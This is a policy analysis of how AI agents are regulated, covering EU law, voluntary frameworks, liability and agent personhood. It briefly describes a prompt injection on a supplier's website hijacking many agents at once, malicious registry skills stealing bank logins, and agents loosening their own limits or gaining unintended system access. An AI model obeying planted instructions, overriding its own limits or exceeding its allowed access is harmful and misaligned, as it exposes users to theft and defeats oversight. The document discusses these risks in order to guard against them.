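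Chan expects the market to do worse at preventing failures that affect many agents at once. If several businesses manage their inventory with the same company's agent, an attacker could hijack all of those agents by putting one prompt injection on a supplier's website. Companies could pool anonymised data to detect this, or agree on "circuit breakers" that restrict agents in an emergency, but few customers choose an agent for such features. In finance, the US government created a council to watch for systemic risks only after the 2008 crisis, and regulators standardised circuit breakers for share trading only after the 1987 crash.

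Chan thinks only one job clearly requires government. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID, the state has to give others a way to check it. Otherwise he wants governments to monitor the market, for example by having consumer agencies test new agents. He thinks they should do more if private infrastructure proves insecure, favours some companies' agents or locks users in. He adds that governments may lack the skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid government-built ones because they fear surveillance.

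Chan has proved partly right. NVIDIA built a version of OpenClaw with a sandbox, and several companies sell identity tools for agents. But the safeguards that exist don't necessarily protect many people. OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default, and in April its developers removed routine approval of commands. ClawHub began checking skills before publication only after attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious ones. Chan foresaw that default settings might not serve users, and by his test there is already a fairly strong case for government action on defaults.

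### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, is the binding law that comes closest to regulating an agent's default settings. Several requirements in the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, match safeguards discussed earlier. Legislators wrote them for software in general, so the second column is an interpretation.

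| Requirement | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| A secure default configuration | The sandbox is on when the owner first starts the agent |
| Security updates, automatic by default where applicable | An owner who never checks for updates still gets the fixes |
| Protection of settings from changes the user hasn't authorised | The agent can't loosen its own limits |
| Records of relevant internal activity, which the user can turn off | The harness logs what the agent does |
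| Easy, permanent removal of the user's data | The owner can erase the agent's memory |

These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer has 24 hours to notify the EU's cybersecurity agency of a flaw that attackers are exploiting and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

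It is not yet clear whether OpenClaw's no-prompt setting would count as a secure default. Manufacturers are supposed to judge many products against European technical standards, but Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that these were not yet available this autumn. The Act requires stricter assessment for some products, including browsers, password managers and smart-home assistants, but it doesn't list agent harnesses.

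The Act also treats similar agents differently depending on where they run. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers software people download or install, but usually not software that runs remotely. A shop that rents an agent in the cloud may therefore get less protection from the Act than one that installs a commercial agent on its own computer.

The Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software differently, as the European Commission clarified in non-binding guidance in July. An individual who gives software away is outside the Act. A company or foundation that sustains free software intended for commercial use may be a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, these duties start on 11 December 2027, including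 the reporting that manufacturers already do. The European Commission confirms that stewards who break the rules face no administrative fines.

The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward, since it supports a free project that companies build into their own products. Microsoft has used OpenClaw's technology in Scout, a set of agents for businesses. If Microsoft sells Scout in the EU as installed software, it will have a manufacturer's full duties, including due diligence on the open-source parts. Microsoft also contributes code to OpenClaw, so some of the resulting fixes may reach users of the free version.

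The Open Source Security Foundation warned that 66% of people working on open-source software were unaware of the deadline or unprepared for it, according to *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026).

### Other binding rules

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules on AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates, some of which changed in July:

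- Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025.
- Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.
- Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

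According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the transparency rules require providers to design agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The shop's invoice agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but it might become so if the owner used it to choose between job applicants.

The AI Act regulates the model more firmly than the harness. A model's autonomy and tool use can help qualify it as having "systemic risk", and its provider must then manage risks that include its use in agents. Enforcement has begun on a small scale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

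Companies that provide agents in the EU face other laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists laws on data protection, digital services, data sharing, network security, product liability and particular sectors. A large company can pay lawyers to work out which of these apply, but a small harness maker may struggle.

Britain is applying its existing data protection law to AI agents. Writing for the data regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says that companies must build privacy into consumer agents from the start, and that the regulator will act against firms that rush to market without meaningful user controls. The regulator's guidance on agents is due in spring 2027.

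California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't specify which settings the publisher of a harness must use. China's March restriction on OpenClaw limits who may use the software but doesn't require its makers to change it.

### Voluntary frameworks

US federal policy on agents relies heavily on voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, and a team to check those controls. They also promised audits and third-party evaluations. The president called this "self-policing". In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine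 frontier models before release. A new federal task force has until about the start of February to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it offers little to someone who installs a skill from a stranger. NIST's identity tenets and the October practices for control incidents deal more directly with how agents are run day to day, but they are also voluntary.

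Singapore has a Model AI Governance Framework written specifically for agents. IMDA applied it to OpenClaw in May, drawing on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA recommends stronger safeguards for businesses and public-facing services than for personal experiments. It describes these as practices that users "can consider adopting", and leaves much of the work to them.

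Australia's cybersecurity agency helped write the five-country guidance on adopting agents mentioned earlier. That guidance is also advisory. Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger* mentions a notice from China's industry ministry among the security warnings about OpenClaw.

Companies can also apply general standards. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* recommends using NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under this approach, every agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, limited access and a date for review or retirement. The shop could do the same with one page of notes.

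### A proposal for agents that buy things

On 11 November, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for agents that make contracts for consumers. It isn't law, and negotiators may change it. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that when consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only purchases that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none. If the agent's provider earned a commission or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

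The rule on commissions is good because it targets a conflict of interest that the user can't see. It might miss a skill like money-radar, whose publisher earned the commissions but didn't provide the agent. Letting users choose their confirmation settings is less promising, because rules that users set themselves did poorly in Yan's experiment. However, a price limit is more precise than the broad categories Yan tested.

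The proposal lets national law decide who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. It also doesn't directly address merchants who hide instructions for agents on product pages.

### One home installation

Suppose a man in Dublin installs a free AI agent that one volunteer maintains. He adds a bill-sorting skill from a public registry, and the skill's script sends his bank login to a thief.

| Party | Main duties under EU law | What the law doesn't require |
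|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | None under the Cyber Resilience Act, because an individual is giving the software away | Safe default settings |
| Registry | None under that Act merely for hosting; the Digital Services Act requires it to deal with reports of illegal content | Checking each skill first, or recalling installed copies |
| Model provider | Documentation under the AI Act and, for models with systemic risk, risk management | Checking the harness or the skill |
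| User | No general duty to secure his own agent | Turning on the sandbox |

The thief has broken the law, but the victim may never find out who he is. The model provider could meet all its duties and still not prevent the theft, because the script can steal the login even if the model makes no mistake.

If the maintainer charged for the software, he would become a manufacturer with the full set of duties. The effect of a donation link is less clear. The Act's recitals list donations that exceed the project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but the Commission's guidance treats a link as harmless even then, unless users effectively have to donate to get access. The registry could also acquire duties if it supplied the software commercially.

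Legislators left this gap partly on purpose, to protect free software. Threatening a volunteer developer with a €15 million fine would probably end the project without making anyone safer. It would be better to require large registries to check skills and recall bad ones. Small registries run by volunteers would need lighter duties.

### Other ways to apply pressure

Large buyers can act faster than legislators. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages EU governments to consider its security requirements when they buy products, and lets them demand more for particular purposes. A ministry could refuse any agent whose sandbox is off by default. The shop would benefit if the maker then shipped the same settings to everyone, but the maker might reserve them for government customers.

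Platforms can refuse agents that don't identify themselves, although US anti-hacking law now gives them less help. Amazon had won an injunction against Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August, holding that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court relied partly on the agent sending screen information through the user's own device, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs entirely in a company's cloud.

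Amazon can still block agents by technical means, as it did with Meta's. The risk of being blocked may be the strongest incentive for agents to carry IDs, since an agent that can't shop is much less useful. But a platform could also use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor's agent, so it would be important for platforms to publish their conditions for entry and apply them equally.

Technical standards make such conditions easier to write. The OpenClaw Foundation has convened councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and business use, and works with more than 30 organisations. That could solve the problem of each organisation waiting for the others to act first. Third parties whom agents might harm also need to be represented on those councils, because the companies involved have their own products to protect.

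Independent audits could help buyers who can't test an agent themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which users, companies or public bodies could pay for. This would suit harnesses maintained by volunteers, who wouldn't have to pay for the attestation themselves. As TRUSTe showed, a certificate is worth little if the certifier doesn't check, so auditors should publish what they tested.

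An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a direct reason to ask how the agent is sandboxed. But to set a price, it needs to know how often agents cause losses, which it can't learn from the available incident records. A single flaw in a popular harness could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, so insurers may limit what they cover.

Liability law gives makers a reason to prevent harm before a regulator gets involved. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and a failure to supply security updates can count as a defect. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the man in Dublin couldn't use it against the volunteer. Someone harmed by a commercial agent would have a better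 chance, though he might have trouble proving that a defect caused the loss rather than his own settings.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

Some proposals would let people sue the agent itself. Hadfield and colleagues describe the "A-corp", a company that humans create and own but only agents operate. In August, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create such companies. Delaware had introduced a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July.

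Legal personhood is a flexible bundle of rights and duties, as it is for ordinary companies. An A-corp could own property and sign contracts, and would have to obey the law and pay tax. A supplier might be more willing to deal with an agent it could sue for breach of contract.

The main objection is that owners could use an A-corp to avoid paying for harm. Suppose someone puts $500 into one and lets its agents order $40,000 of milk from Hartley Dairy. The dairy can sue the A-corp and win, but it can collect only $500. Ordinary companies already create this problem, and agents could make it worse by setting up and emptying companies much faster than people can.

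Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of capital or insurance, or make owners liable when they leave an A-corp too poor to cover foreseeable losses. Such rules might make an A-corp tolerable, but it would then have little advantage over an ordinary company. Hadfield and colleagues point out that existing law on negligence, property and companies can hold people responsible for agents. They also mention a separate argument for personhood, based on agents' own wellbeing, which their workshop did not take up.

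The American appeals court took the opposite approach in the Amazon case, calling Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". In the shop's case, treating the agent as a tool is simpler and fairer to the dairy, which can bill the owner.

### How soon to make safeguards compulsory

The case for acting early is that bad defaults and weak protocols become harder to change as more people depend on them. The Border Gateway Protocol still lets networks make false claims about routes, long after engineers understood the danger. Waiting for evidence also means waiting until people are harmed, as ClawHub's early users were.

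But an early mandate can lock the wrong safeguard into law. In 2025, a legislature might have required a person to approve every command, a check that did far worse than an automatic reviewer in Anthropic's later test. The Cyber Resilience Act's lists of software components raise the same worry. Speakers at an open-source conference in Prague considered those checks already obsolete because of generative AI, according to LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

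A sensible law would require results that lawmakers are unlikely to regret requiring, and leave the methods to standards that experts can revise. An agent that reads strangers' messages should start with limited access. Commercial makers should supply security updates, large registries should be able to recall malicious skills, and companies should report serious incidents promptly. Incident reporting is especially suitable for an early mandate because the reports would provide evidence for later rules. Lawmakers should not require agent IDs until at least one protocol works between unrelated businesses.

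### Grades for requirements and their enforcement

The table grades requirements and enforcement separately because a law can exist without anyone enforcing it. For requirements, "in general use" means a binding rule applies now, "available but optional" means the rule is voluntary, and "specified" means the rule is a proposal or starts later. For enforcement, "available but optional" means an authority has the power to act but does not have to.

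| Requirement | Does it exist? | Can anyone enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults in commercial software | Specified | Specified | The EU rules and fines apply from December 2027 |
| Reports of exploited flaws by manufacturers | In general use | Specified | Reporting began in September 2026, but the Act's fines start with the full regime |
| Security policies for open-source stewards | Specified | Specified, without fines | Authorities will be able to require cooperation |
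| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | In general use | Available but optional | The Commission can fine providers and has begun asking questions |
| Audits under the White House accord | Available but optional | Missing | Companies agreed to police themselves |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Available but optional | Missing | IMDA presents its advice as good practice |
| Confirmation rules for shopping agents | Specified | Specified | The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal |
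| Safe defaults from individual volunteers | Missing | Missing | The July guidance places them outside the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Checks on skills by registries | Missing (provisional) | Missing (provisional) | Hosting alone creates no such duty under the Cyber Resilience Act |
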